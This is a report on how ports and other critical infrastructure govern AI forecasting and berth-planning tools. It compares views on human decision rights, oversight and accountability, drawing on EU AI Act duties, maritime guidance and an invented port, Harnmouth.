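# Governance and accountability of AI decision support in ports and other critical infrastructure

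## How ports work, what AI tools advise on, and who decides

AI decision support is software that learns from data, or searches a very large number of options, and gives a person a forecast or a recommended plan. Seaports use it to predict when ships will arrive and plan where each will berth along the quay. It can also inform much slower decisions, such as whether to build a new berth. Governance of AI decision support covers who makes the decision, who checks the software's advice and the people who use it, and who is accountable when a decision goes wrong. Many of the same questions arise in power grids, railways and air traffic control. Like ports, these are critical infrastructure, the facilities and services whose failure would seriously disrupt a country's safety, economy or daily life.

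In a port these questions have no obvious answer, because no single body runs the place.

### Who does what in a port

A port authority is the usually public body that manages a port's land, waters and development. *Port Authorities* (Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue, 2026), a set of university teaching slides, lists three traditional jobs for it: landlord, regulator and operator. The landlord looks after the land and provides piers and dredged waterways. The regulator sets fees and enforces safety and security rules. The operator's work includes loading and storing cargo. Port authorities did this job poorly, according to the slides, and it has largely passed to terminal operators, specialised companies that rent their sites for up to 30 years.

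Economists call the result the landlord model. As the World Bank describes it, the public side plans and regulates the port and owns the land and basic infrastructure, while private companies lease the terminals, put up their own buildings and install their own equipment. Most large and medium-sized ports work this way. *Public and Private Roles in Port Management*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, explains that the rent commonly depends on the size of the site and how much the tenant must invest in it. In a public service port, by contrast, one public agency owns and controls everything, though such ports are becoming rarer, according to *Main Port Governance Models*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy.

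Under such a lease, a terminal operator that buys its own cranes will usually buy its own planning software too, and will hold the records of what each crane did. The port authority owns the land, and much of its power over the operator comes from the contract. PPIAF's *Labor Toolkit*, guidance from an infrastructure advisory facility at the World Bank, assigns the port authority to monitor whether tenants keep to their lease, and leaves complaints about anticompetitive behaviour to a competition regulator. The authority may not be neutral, because some port authorities buy a minority stake, of perhaps 10 percent, in the company that runs a terminal. Where several terminals compete, PPIAF advises the authority to hold shares in all of them or in none.

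The harbour master is the official responsible for safe ship movements in port waters. According to PPIAF's *Marine services*, the harbour master coordinates the marine services, assigns ships to public berths (a private operator plans the berths inside its own terminal), often has police powers, and should have full command in an emergency. PPIAF also argues that harbour masters should work as independently as possible of the port's commercial managers. Shipping lines will always press for preferential treatment because time in port costs them money, but a gas carrier has to meet the same safety rules whoever owns it.

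Several groups of workers depend on the harbour master's timing. Pilots are mariners with local knowledge who board a ship and guide it into port. Tugs push and pull it into position, and mooring crews tie it up. All of them have to be in place when the ship arrives, and the port has a limited number of each.

Shipping lines run the ships and want them back at sea quickly. Customs officers clear the cargo, and hauliers and railways take it inland. A haulier has no say in the berth plan, but if a ship slips from Tuesday to Wednesday, the haulier's truck arrives for a container that is still at sea. A transport or ports ministry sits above all of them and usually prepares and carries out national ports policy, as PPIAF notes. Notteboom and colleagues count approving master plans, which set out a port's long-term development, among the tasks of port policy.

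### The arrival forecast

An arrival forecast starts with data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. The most basic forecast divides a ship's distance from port by its speed. A ship 60 km away and moving at 20 km/h should arrive in three hours, or in four if it slows to 15 km/h.

Ships rarely hold one speed, because they slow down for traffic, for the tide, and to let the pilot climb aboard. A machine-learning model accounts for this by learning from past voyages. Its developers collect old ship tracks with known arrival times, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are as close as possible to those times. In use, the model takes the ship's latest position and speed, predicts an arrival time, and updates it as new signals come in.

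Developers usually score arrival forecasts by their average error. They take the gap in minutes between each ship's forecast and actual arrival, ignore whether the ship was early or late, and average the gaps.

### The berth and crane plan

A berth plan assigns arriving ships to quay positions and times. According to *SGICT Builds an Optimization*, an account of a planning tool at a Shanghai container terminal, a planner must decide when each ship berths and leaves, where along the quay it lies, and how many cranes work on it. Each ship can be drawn on a chart as a rectangle whose width is the ship's length and whose height is the time it stays. The planner has to fit the rectangles onto the chart without overlap and without using more cranes than the terminal owns.

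The number of possible berthing orders grows quickly with the number of ships. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, told Arab News that 20 ships competing for berths give about 2.4 quintillion (2.4 × 10^18) possible orders. There are 20 candidates for first place, 19 for second and so on, so the total is 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or 20!. A computer that checked a billion orders every second would take about 77 years to check them all, and a twenty-first ship would multiply the work by 21. Assigning cranes, storage space and trucks adds still more combinations.

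Because there are so many possible orders, a planner working by hand can find a workable plan without knowing how far it is from the best one, and replanning around a single late ship can take a morning. Most of the orders are impractical, such as those that serve Friday's ship before Monday's, and neither a planner nor a good program checks them one by one.

An optimisation program needs a score to search by. The tool in Shanghai aims for few late departures and low operating costs. A simplified version of such a score is

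minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ + C

where L is the number of hours by which each ship leaves late, w is the penalty for each of those hours, and C is the operating cost. The program looks for the plan with the lowest total among the plans that respect the physical limits.

Somebody has to choose the penalties, and that choice can decide which ship goes first. Suppose two ships reach one free berth at the same time. The large ship needs 20 hours of work and should leave within 22. The small one needs 5 hours and should leave within 10. If the large ship goes first, the small one leaves 15 hours late. If the small ship goes first, the large one leaves 3 hours late. When penalties and operating costs are equal, the program puts the small ship first because that causes less delay. But if the terminal operator sets the hourly penalty for the large ship at more than five times the small ship's,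 perhaps because of its contract with the large ship's line, the program puts the large ship first, and the small ship's owner can't tell why from the finished schedule.

Planning programs of this kind come from operations research, an older field than machine learning, and some engineers would not call them AI. The person who has to approve the plan is in much the same position whether or not the program is called AI. Park also described a newer method, reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries strategies in a simulated port and learns which ones reduce waiting.

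Park acknowledged that both lack safety rules that experienced staff know but nobody has written down, such as not berthing a ship with hazardous cargo next to certain other vessels. A program can apply such a rule only if someone enters it. Park would make critical safety rules fixed limits that the program cannot relax to save time, and would leave the final decision to a person.

### The capacity forecast

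A capacity forecast covers decades. Analysts project how much cargo will arrive, usually from past volumes and assumptions about trade and economic growth. They convert the cargo into hours of berth and crane work and look for the year when demand will exceed what the port can handle. Machine learning can do part of the projection by finding patterns in past traffic, but it still needs assumptions about the future, which may not resemble the past.

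Small differences in those assumptions can greatly change when a port is expected to run out of room. If a port handles 1 million containers a year and has room for 1.5 million, it will fill up in a little over eight years at 5 percent annual growth, or almost fourteen at 3 percent. Recent growth is an unreliable guide to which rate to use. Arab News reports that Saudi Arabia's state-run ports handled 10.58 percent more container traffic in 2025 than in 2024, and anyone who extended that one year's growth would expect traffic to double in about seven years.

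Feedback is also far slower than for the other tools. A harbour master finds out the same day that an arrival forecast was wrong, but a port authority may have built for the predicted traffic before anyone can tell whether it will come. The World Bank's *Timelines for Change* points out that master plans run for decades and political cycles only for years. The officials who commissioned a forecast may therefore never see it tested.

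### What ports have reported so far

The clearest figures come from Incheon in South Korea, where the port authority, a public enterprise, launched an AI arrival forecast in June 2026 that it had developed with Inha University, according to PortNews (2026). Over five months, the arrival times that ships declared were wrong by an average of 18.8 minutes and the AI forecasts by 4.5 minutes, a reduction of 76 percent. The tide at Incheon can rise and fall by nine or ten metres, so the inner harbour lies behind a lock. Accurate forecasts matter there because an unexpected delay of 20 minutes can tie up the lock chamber and hold back the whole queue, as Blueconomy's *Con l'IA il porto di Incheon ottimizza l'uso delle chiuse* explains.

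Still, this is the port authority's own measurement, and both averages cover only the final stretch between Palmido Island and the lock, about 16 km. A ship making 10 knots covers that in 52 minutes, which leaves little time to call out a pilot. The service now includes ships more than 60 km away, where an accurate forecast would be more useful, but the reports give no error for that distance. The comparison is also weak, because a forecast that tracks a ship minute by minute should beat a time the crew declared in advance. It would help to know how much of the gain would have come from simply dividing distance by speed. A harbour master also can't tell from an average how bad the worst forecasts were. PortNews reports shorter waits for pilots, tugs and mooring crews, but gives no figure.

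The Chinese port of Qingdao says it has gone further. Its Berth Planning Agent went into operation in November 2025, according to People's Daily's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*. Planners used to combine 132 variables by hand and revise the plan several times a day, but the new system produces a plan within seconds. Zhao Weili, who directs an automation centre at the port, put its "berthing accuracy" at around 80 percent.

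That number is hard to interpret because the article does not define it or give the planners' own score for comparison. It could be the share of ships that berthed where and when the system had planned, or the share of plans that staff accepted unchanged. On either reading, about one case in five did not go as the system had planned.

A more important uncertainty is whether the finished plan goes to people or straight to machines. People's Daily reports that the system sends instructions directly to port equipment and terminal systems, while *Qingdao uses AI to berth bulk carriers*, an article in the trade magazine Dry Cargo International, reports that the information goes to the operators of that equipment. Operators who receive the plan can refuse to carry it out. If the system instructs the equipment directly, however, the software does more than advise for at least part of the job, and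 whoever is supposed to check it must do so within seconds or afterwards.

AD Ports Group and NYU Abu Dhabi plan to spend several years developing a system to predict arrivals and improve berth allocation, according to the Gulf News article *New AI-powered platform aims to improve berth planning and reduce port delays*. The project has no results yet, and the company expects to pilot the system at selected terminals before any wider use.

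Other published numbers need similar care. The Shanghai terminal expects its planning tool to raise vessel-handling productivity by at least 15 percent, but this is a projection, not a measured result. Pusan National University (2025) announced a model that forecasts how long ships will stay in port, which every berth plan depends on. The university reported "up to 28%" higher accuracy than traditional methods, but that is its best case on data from Busan, and the model was a research result, not a working service. Ports also differ greatly in how ready they are for such tools, and Aalborg University cites their wide differences in digitalisation as a reason to study AI adoption in ports.

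Park told Arab News that greater accuracy is worth something only if people make better decisions because of it. He would measure time spent waiting offshore, time in port, crane productivity, safety incidents, and how often staff override the AI's recommendations, all against a baseline that allows for seasons and changes in traffic. That is more demanding than anything these ports have published.

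### Deciding, overseeing and answering

Three terms help to distinguish the arguments about these systems. A decision right is the recognised authority to make, change or veto a given decision. Oversight means watching an AI system, or the organisation using it, with the power to intervene. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can hold a decision right but have little oversight or accountability. For example, a night-shift planner may have the authority to change a berth plan, while a manager oversees the software and the company is accountable to its customers.

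This report takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens. Bovens complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions, and proposed limiting it to a specific relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum might be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The definition has seven conditions: (1) there is a relationship between the actor and the forum, in which the actor is (2) obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct; the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the actor may face consequences.

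Scholars dispute the last condition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens agrees with those who think the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a wrong put right. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

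This test is fairly strict, and some things that often pass for accountability fail it. Transparency alone is one of them. According to Segye Ilbo's *인천항만공사, 선박 도착시간 인공지능 예측 운영 효율성 향상*, Incheon's port authority publishes its arrival forecasts on its website. This is useful to a tug crew, but it does not oblige anybody to explain a bad forecast. Consultation also fails because it comes before the decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense comes after. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment, allows that a forum may monitor the actor while the work is going on but still places accountability essentially afterwards. Much of what people call AI oversight happens at that earlier stage.

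Software cannot be the actor under this definition. A court can fine a terminal operator, and a board can dismiss a harbour master, but nobody can oblige a berth-planning program to justify itself. The program's records may help people justify their decisions.

### Harnmouth, an invented port

Harnmouth is a fictional landlord port with a public port authority, a harbour master, and one container terminal that a private company leases and runs for several competing shipping lines. It has all three AI tools, and this report uses three decisions there to show how the rival views on governance differ.

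| Decision | Advice | Time scale | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ordering pilots and tugs | Arrival forecast | Hours | Harbour master |
| B. Assigning berths among competing lines | Berth and crane plan | Days | Terminal operator |
| C. Building a new berth | Capacity forecast | Years | Port authority and ministry |

Decision A comes up several times a night. For example, at 2:00 a.m. the forecast predicts that a tanker will reach the pilot station at 6:00, but its captain has declared 7:30. The harbour master has one rested pilot and two free tugs. If she orders them for 6:00 and the captain was right, they sit idle for an hour and a half while another ship waits for them. She can radio the tanker to check its arrival time. If something goes wrong, she will have to explain her decision to the port authority, or to investigators after an accident, and they can compare the forecast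 with what the ship did.

In decision B the terminal operator faces the two ships from the earlier example, which belong to rival lines. Its program puts the large ship first, and the small one leaves 15 hours late. The small ship's owner can complain to the operator, to the port authority as landlord, or to a competition regulator. For the complaint to succeed, the owner would have to learn which penalties the program used. The software company may have supplied them as default settings that nobody at the terminal ever looked at, in which case the operator had the right to make the decision but never really exercised it. The hauliers whose containers are on the late ship have no contract with the terminal.

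Decision C begins with a forecast that traffic will grow by 5 percent a year. The port authority proposes a new berth, the ministry approves it, and public money pays for the quay. If the port builds and growth is only 3 percent, the berth will be half empty for years, but if it does not build and growth reaches 7 percent, ships will queue offshore. There is plenty of time to check the forecast before the decision, much more than the harbour master has. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, so a parliament or an audit office can still question the ministry ten years later, though the minister who signed and the analysts who chose 5 percent may have left long before.

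## The view that a named person must make every decision

One view is that a named person should make every decision at Harnmouth. Under this view, the software may forecast and recommend, but nobody orders a tug or moves a ship until someone with the right to refuse has agreed. People who hold this view need not be hostile to AI. Shinkyu Park, the engineer who would leave the final decision on berths to a person, expects ports to benefit a good deal from such tools.

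### The case for it

Park gave Arab News an imaginary example. On a Sunday, a model uses AIS signals to predict that a ship will arrive on Tuesday, about ten hours early. Three ships will then need the same berths while the storage yard is nearly full. The program recommends moving a ship to a nearby berth or asking one to slow down. When the planner reports that a berth is under maintenance, the program revises its recommendations within minutes. "The planner still makes the call," Park said, but with two days' notice.

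A maintenance closure is easier to enter into a program than Park's unwritten rule about where to berth hazardous cargo. The program may not be able to learn that rule from old berth plans, which show where each ship lay but not why. If planners have always kept two kinds of ship apart, the data contain no accidents caused by berthing them together from which the program could learn.

This argument weakens a little each time someone writes a rule down. Park suggests that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could turn plain-language instructions from staff into rules for the planning program. Once a rule is built in as a fixed limit, the program will probably apply it more reliably at 4:00 a.m. than a tired planner would. The program's missing knowledge is therefore a reason to have a person approve every plan only while the list of rules may be incomplete. In a busy port,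 that could always be the case, because new cargoes and new kinds of ship keep arriving.

Supporters can also argue that a public decision should be made by someone who can give reasons for it. Nobody can hold software to account. If the harbour master really made the decision, she can tell an investigator that the captain had confirmed his time by radio and that another ship needed the tugs; otherwise she can only report what the program recommended. A port authority could answer for an automatic decision as an organisation, without naming anybody, but someone there would still have to supply the reason, and that is easier if one person weighed the matter at the time. The argument is weaker for a private terminal operator, which owes explanations mainly to its customers and its landlord.

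Finally, an AI system that can only advise does less damage when it fails. A faulty berth plan harms nobody until a person carries it out, whereas a program that controls equipment may already have moved a crane. Staff who make decisions every day are also better prepared to work without the software, which gives the port a stronger fallback, the tested way of working when the AI system is wrong, unavailable or switched off.

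But a person can reject only the advice she receives. If a ship's AIS transmitter fails and the forecast leaves the ship out, she gets no recommendation to veto.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, turns part of this view into legal duties. It divides them between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a planning program to Harnmouth's terminal operator, the company is the provider and the operator is the deployer.

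Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking
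- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

For a berth-planning program, a safe state might mean that the last approved plan stays in force, because a blank screen would be unsafe when several ships are approaching.

None of this obliges a person to approve each recommendation. Article 14 has such a rule only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the article requires only that a person be able to step in.

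The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must monitor the system, and must suspend it and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Beyond that, the deployer is largely free to organise its own staff. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers more than 30 pages of guidance on Article 14 alone in its *Human oversight guideline*.

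Both articles cover only high-risk systems, a legal category that may not include berth-planning software. A port whose system falls outside the category could still require the same abilities in its contract with the software company.

### Who decides in vessel traffic services

People in shipping argued about advice from shore long before AI. A vessel traffic service (VTS) watches ships by radar, AIS and radio and gives them information and warnings. As these services became more sophisticated, some people feared that they would interfere with the responsibility of the master, the ship's captain, for navigating the vessel. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, responded with guidelines in 1985, according to its *Vessel Traffic Services*. The guidelines recommended VTS for places such as port approaches and areas with dangerous cargoes, but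 left decisions about navigation and manoeuvring with the master. IMO adopted new VTS guidelines in December 2021, and the UK then updated its policy for harbour authorities in *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022).

The 1985 rule is a useful precedent for the named-person view. It gives the decision to someone who is on the ship and can see what is happening, however good the equipment ashore is. But it covers only who handles the ship, not who orders the tugs or which ship gets the berth.

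There is little guidance on AI for the people ashore. The International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation (IALA), which draws up standards for VTS, issued an introductory guideline on AI (IALA, 2022), and a revised draft went to all its committees in January 2026. In its March reply, *Response to the review and update G1178* (IALA, 2026), the VTS committee suggested that VTS operators may need to understand how AI recommendations arise, the limits of probabilistic models, and the importance of human oversight.

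These were ideas for training courses, not a rule about who decides. The committee also wrote that it was unaware of any AI projects or studies in IALA's field. Yet six months earlier another IALA committee had received a paper from two Singaporean public bodies on using large language models in VTS. Six of IALA's *Guidelines* are dated June 2026. They cover subjects such as recruiting VTS operators and training them remotely, and none has AI in its title.

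The EU has asked IMO to go further for equipment on board. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), written for the May meeting of IMO's safety committee, proposes standards for AI that performs a safety function in navigation and radio equipment. Crews would have to be able to understand the system, monitor it and intervene. The proposal describes how a crew may accept wrong data without question, or ignore a valid warning because it does not trust the equipment. The standards would not cover a port's planning software.

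### A procedure from air traffic control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step what a person overseeing an AI system does. One of its worked examples is air traffic control, where AI tools can forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of possible collisions and recommend new paths. Such a tool may solve one conflict but create another, or may lack information the controller has.

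The controller first monitors the system, comparing its predictions with radar and reports from people on the ground. She then assesses the risk by considering whether the recommendation differs from what she would expect, how reliable the system has been recently, how confident she is in her own judgement, and how busy she is. She chooses a response only after these steps.

Harnmouth's harbour master can respond in the same ways at 2:00 a.m., when the forecast time for the tanker is 6:00 and its captain has declared 7:30.

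| Response | Air traffic controller | Harbour master |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Uses the recommended path | Orders the pilot and tugs for 6:00 |
| Modify | Adjusts part of the recommendation | Orders the pilot for 6:00 and the tugs for later |
| Override | Uses her own judgement instead | Orders both for 7:30 |
| Seek verification | Asks a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff | Radios the tanker |
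| Disable | Switches off a function for a time and works by hand | Uses declared times for the rest of the night |
| Escalate | Calls technical support or logs the fault for later study | Reports the error to the forecast's supplier |

A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons would leave out most of these options. Seeking verification is probably the most useful one in a port, because a ship, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait while somebody calls to check.

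An air traffic controller may decide what one aircraft does, but several groups share the oversight. Supervisors watch the workload and can split a busy sector of airspace or merge quiet ones. Engineers study the logs for patterns of error, and compliance staff check that everyone follows the regulations. This arrangement fits the named-person view imperfectly, and it can blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that a controller and a supervisor may be unclear about who is responsible, and they found a similar risk in a hiring example with two appointed overseers. That is a good argument for naming one person for each decision, even where many people share the checking.

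The procedure grew out of a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Teams of co-authors tested it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They showed that people can complete the template and that doing so exposes gaps in responsibility. They did not measure whether controllers who follow the procedure catch more errors, or whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, which is how Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight.

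### When a decision right is real

A person can formally complete all these steps without deciding anything. One test is whether she would have rejected a bad recommendation. If she would have signed whatever appeared on the screen, the program made the decision.

To pass this test, the named person needs time to examine the recommendation before it takes effect. She also needs information that does not come from the program, because comparing a forecast with a chart drawn from the same forecast will never reveal an error. She must have the skill to understand what a discrepancy means, the authority to change the plan without senior approval, and the freedom to disagree without suffering for it. If any one of these is missing, the others don't help much. For example, an expert with full authority can do little more than agree if she has only 30 seconds to review the recommendation.

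Article 26 covers skill and authority. It does not mention time or freedom from penalties, though the word "support" could be read broadly to include both. Gaube and colleagues come closer to the full list, with conditions for successful oversight that include timely information, permission to act, skill, willingness, and the effort and drawbacks of stepping in.

Managers can easily overlook the penalty for disagreeing with the program, since it need not be a reprimand. Suppose Harnmouth's terminal pays its planners a bonus for crane productivity. A planner who overrides a good plan lowers the figure, and everyone can see who did it, whereas one who accepts a bad plan can blame the program. After a few months, most planners would accept nearly every plan it proposes.

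Park's proposal to count how often staff override the AI could have the same effect if managers treat each override as a mistake. A very low count may mean either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics of the named-person view object that busy people will approve almost anything. Suppose the terminal's program issues a new plan every ten minutes, or 72 plans in a twelve-hour shift. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the planner needs 9 hours and 36 minutes to check them all. That leaves her less than two and a half hours for phone calls, meals and the rest of her job. She will probably check the first few plans carefully and then approve the rest without checking them.

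Gaube and colleagues give further reasons to expect this. People are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. The result may be an illusion of control, in which the overseer has the responsibility but no real means of preventing harm. Approval without real review can then be worse than no approval, because the terminal operator can blame a software fault on the planner who signed, even though she didn't choose the software or have time to check it.

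Some organisations already seem to treat oversight as paperwork. When they have to show who oversees their AI under Article 26, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Defenders reply that this is bad management, which better staffing and interface design can prevent. The program could keep its plan steady and request approval only when it proposes moving a ship. Six such checks in a shift would take 48 minutes. The screen could show what has changed and how uncertain the new arrival time is. At busy hours, a second planner could take over some of the ships, much as a supervisor splits a sector of airspace. VTS centres already have IALA guidelines, dated January 2022, on the related problems of staffing levels and the use of decision-support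 tools.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim. If the planner sees only the changes that the program flags, whoever set the flagging threshold has made the other decisions in advance. A terminal that bought the program to save planners' time may also not want to pay for more staff.

Staffing does not solve the problem of lost skill either. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. To keep their skills, planners might have to work some shifts without the program, and the benefit would have to justify the delay. Experiments are needed to determine how far any of these measures reduces automation bias.

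### The three decisions at Harnmouth

Ordering pilots and tugs (decision A) suits this view well. The harbour master makes the decision only a few times a night, has the authority to make it, and can radio the tanker for information that does not come from the forecast. But that information can be less accurate than the forecast. At Incheon, the arrival times that ships declared were less accurate on average than the AI forecasts. A harbour master who always believed the captain would keep her authority to decide but lose most of the benefit of the software. She needs a record of how accurate both sources have been, especially for ships still far from port, and an assurance that nobody will blame her for one idle tug. The tanker's captain still decides how to handle the ship, whatever she orders.

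In the berth dispute (decision B), a planner's signature may not mean much. If the planner sees only the finished schedule, she cannot explain to the small ship's owner why the ship has to wait. She could if the program also showed her the penalties and the alternative plan that puts the small ship first. Even then, she may hesitate to overrule a penalty that reflects her employer's contract with the large ship's shipping line.

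The person who approves the penalties has more influence over this dispute than the person who approves the plan. A terminal operator that takes the named-person view seriously would also have a named manager approve the penalties, including any that the software company supplied as defaults. The planner would still check each plan for things the penalties leave out, such as hazardous cargo.

For the new berth (decision C), the ministry has months to question the forecast, and the law already gives somebody the power to approve the project. The difficulty is getting independent information. If the port authority wants the berth and also commissioned the only forecast, the minister has little to compare it with. She could ask other analysts for a second forecast, or at least ask what happens at 3 and 7 percent growth as well as 5.

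An audit office that examines the project years later will need more than a name on the approval. The ministry would also have to record who chose the growth rate, which other rates they considered and why the minister accepted their choice. The auditors could then judge the decision by what people knew when they made it.

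## The view that decision authority should depend on the task and the possible harm

A rival to the named-person view holds that the amount of human control should depend on the task and the possible harm. Software could order a tug by itself on a quiet night, but it would need a person's approval to berth a gas carrier. It would only supply figures for a decision about building a new quay. Under the named-person view, someone with the right to refuse must agree to each of these decisions.

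### Why one rule for every tool wastes attention

Suppose a planner at Harnmouth's terminal has four hours in a shift to check 40 recommendations from the program. Of these, 38 would reschedule a crane or truck by a few minutes, and two would move a ship with hazardous cargo to a different berth. If she divides her time equally, each recommendation gets six minutes. If the program carries out the 38 small changes itself and she spends half an hour checking a sample of them, she has an hour and three quarters for each berth change. She probably won't need that long, but she'll have time to call the ship and ask what is on board.

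Supporters of this view would sort decisions by how quickly somebody must act, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much harm an error could do. For example, a harbour master can cancel a tug order until the tug sails. Nobody can undo an accident in which a crane lowers a container onto an occupied truck, and a quay built in the wrong place will stay there for decades.

Decisions have to be sorted in advance, though, and a change that looks small may not be. For example, moving a ship 50 metres along the quay could break an unwritten rule about which vessels its cargo must be kept away from. Park worries about rules of this kind.

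### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a way to decide which of a system's functions to automate, and how far. Their model has four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives, and acting on the choice. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from low to high, whereas an older, widely used scale placed the whole system on one of ten levels.

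| Function | Arrival forecast | Berth and crane plan | Capacity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: AIS signals arrive automatically | High: the program takes in arrival times and crane availability | Low: analysts select the data |
| Analysing it | High: the model predicts a time | High: the program compares many plans | Partial: software finds patterns, analysts assume growth rates |
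| Choosing | None | Fairly high: the program recommends one plan | None |
| Acting | None | None if a planner issues the plan, high if the program instructs equipment | None |

A berth program that makes recommendations and one that sends instructions to cranes may have the same entries in the first three rows of the table. A planner can reject a recommendation, but when the program instructs a crane directly, staff must either prevent errors beforehand with tests and fixed limits or stop the crane while it is moving. The bottom row is uncertain for Qingdao because reports conflict over whether people or machines receive the plan.

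The model is often more useful for describing what a system does than for deciding how much authority the system should have. Its main criteria for a good design are the workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill of the people who work with the system. The system's reliability and the risks of a wrong decision are secondary criteria.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work and can create new coordination demands. For example, once the terminal's program instructs the cranes, the planner checks the program's plans instead of making her own, and she may have to call the crane supervisor to find out what instructions it has just sent. If software makes all the harmless decisions, planners might also lose the practice they need to make the dangerous ones.

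### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, go further and recommend how much authority to give AI in different kinds of infrastructure. The two researchers, at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, describe four modes:

- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts without routine human involvement, inside preset safety limits and with a fallback. Their example is balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds.
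- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over. They recommend this for steady operation and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance.
- **Human in the loop.** The system cannot proceed until a person approves. This suits decisions where an error could do major harm, such as how to restore a service after a failure.
- **Human in command.** People set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the AI works only within them. They reserve this mode for crises and disaster recovery.

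"On the loop" and "in the loop" differ in practice when the person does nothing. If the planner is on the phone for ten minutes, a program with a human on the loop moves the ship anyway, while a program with a human in the loop waits for her. Under the named-person view, there would be a human in the loop in every case.

Sharma and Pursiainen choose among the modes based on the complexity of the task, the risk, the severity of an error, the time available, the operator's workload and the law. They make human approval the default in hospitals because errors can be fatal. For transport, they recommend supervision in routine operation, and human approval or command in emergencies and for high-consequence decisions. For spacecraft, they recommend full automation or supervision for routine work because communication delays make constant human control impractical.

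In Sharma and Pursiainen's power-grid example, an electrical failure can spread before a person has read the alarm, so the safest response to a serious danger may be an automatic one rather than one that needs human approval. They accept this arrangement only if the system's design and safeguards assure safety. Similarly, if a sensor in a port detects somebody under a crane, the crane should stop at once, without waiting for a planner to agree.

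In a crisis, however, proponents of this view want tighter limits on the software. AI can handle the kinds of variation that appear in its training data, but a crisis may combine events in ways not found in any data. A system might then fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The damage may also spread, because infrastructures depend on each other, especially on electricity and communications. Suppose a cyberattack stops customs clearance and the railway at Harnmouth. The berth program registers free berths and keeps bringing ships in, so the yard fills with containers that cannot leave.

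Sharma and Pursiainen recognise that people have limits in a crisis too. Stress narrows their attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. But people can still reinterpret the situation and make value judgements, such as whether a ship carrying medicine should go ahead of one carrying cars.

This argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no trial of whether matching modes to tasks in this way prevents accidents. It also concerns AI in physical machines, such as inspection drones and autonomous ships, so its advice on transport applies to port scheduling only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a program instructs cranes directly.

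### Control rooms for power, railways and air traffic

Control rooms resemble port planning more closely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) covers power networks, railways and air traffic management. The team included staff from the grid operators TenneT and RTE and the Swiss railway SBB.

They describe three ways of dividing the work. Under AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act, so each needs information about what the other is doing. Otherwise, a planner could give berth 3 to one ship while the program gives it to another. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of simple automatic functions and ideally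 never has to intervene. If something fails, the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation where people can control the details.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that designers need to reconsider the division of tasks for each field and situation, rather than use a single division for all infrastructure. One reason is that the time available to review a recommendation varies. Some air traffic planning happens up to seven days before the flights, which leaves ample time, whereas a controller separating two aircraft has very little.

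Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the example of GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines, which can set off a large blackout, up to 24 hours ahead. Operators see several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, instead of one plan to accept or reject, and they keep full control of what happens. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider giving the tool more authority only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. In 2025 it still lacked measures of its own uncertainty.

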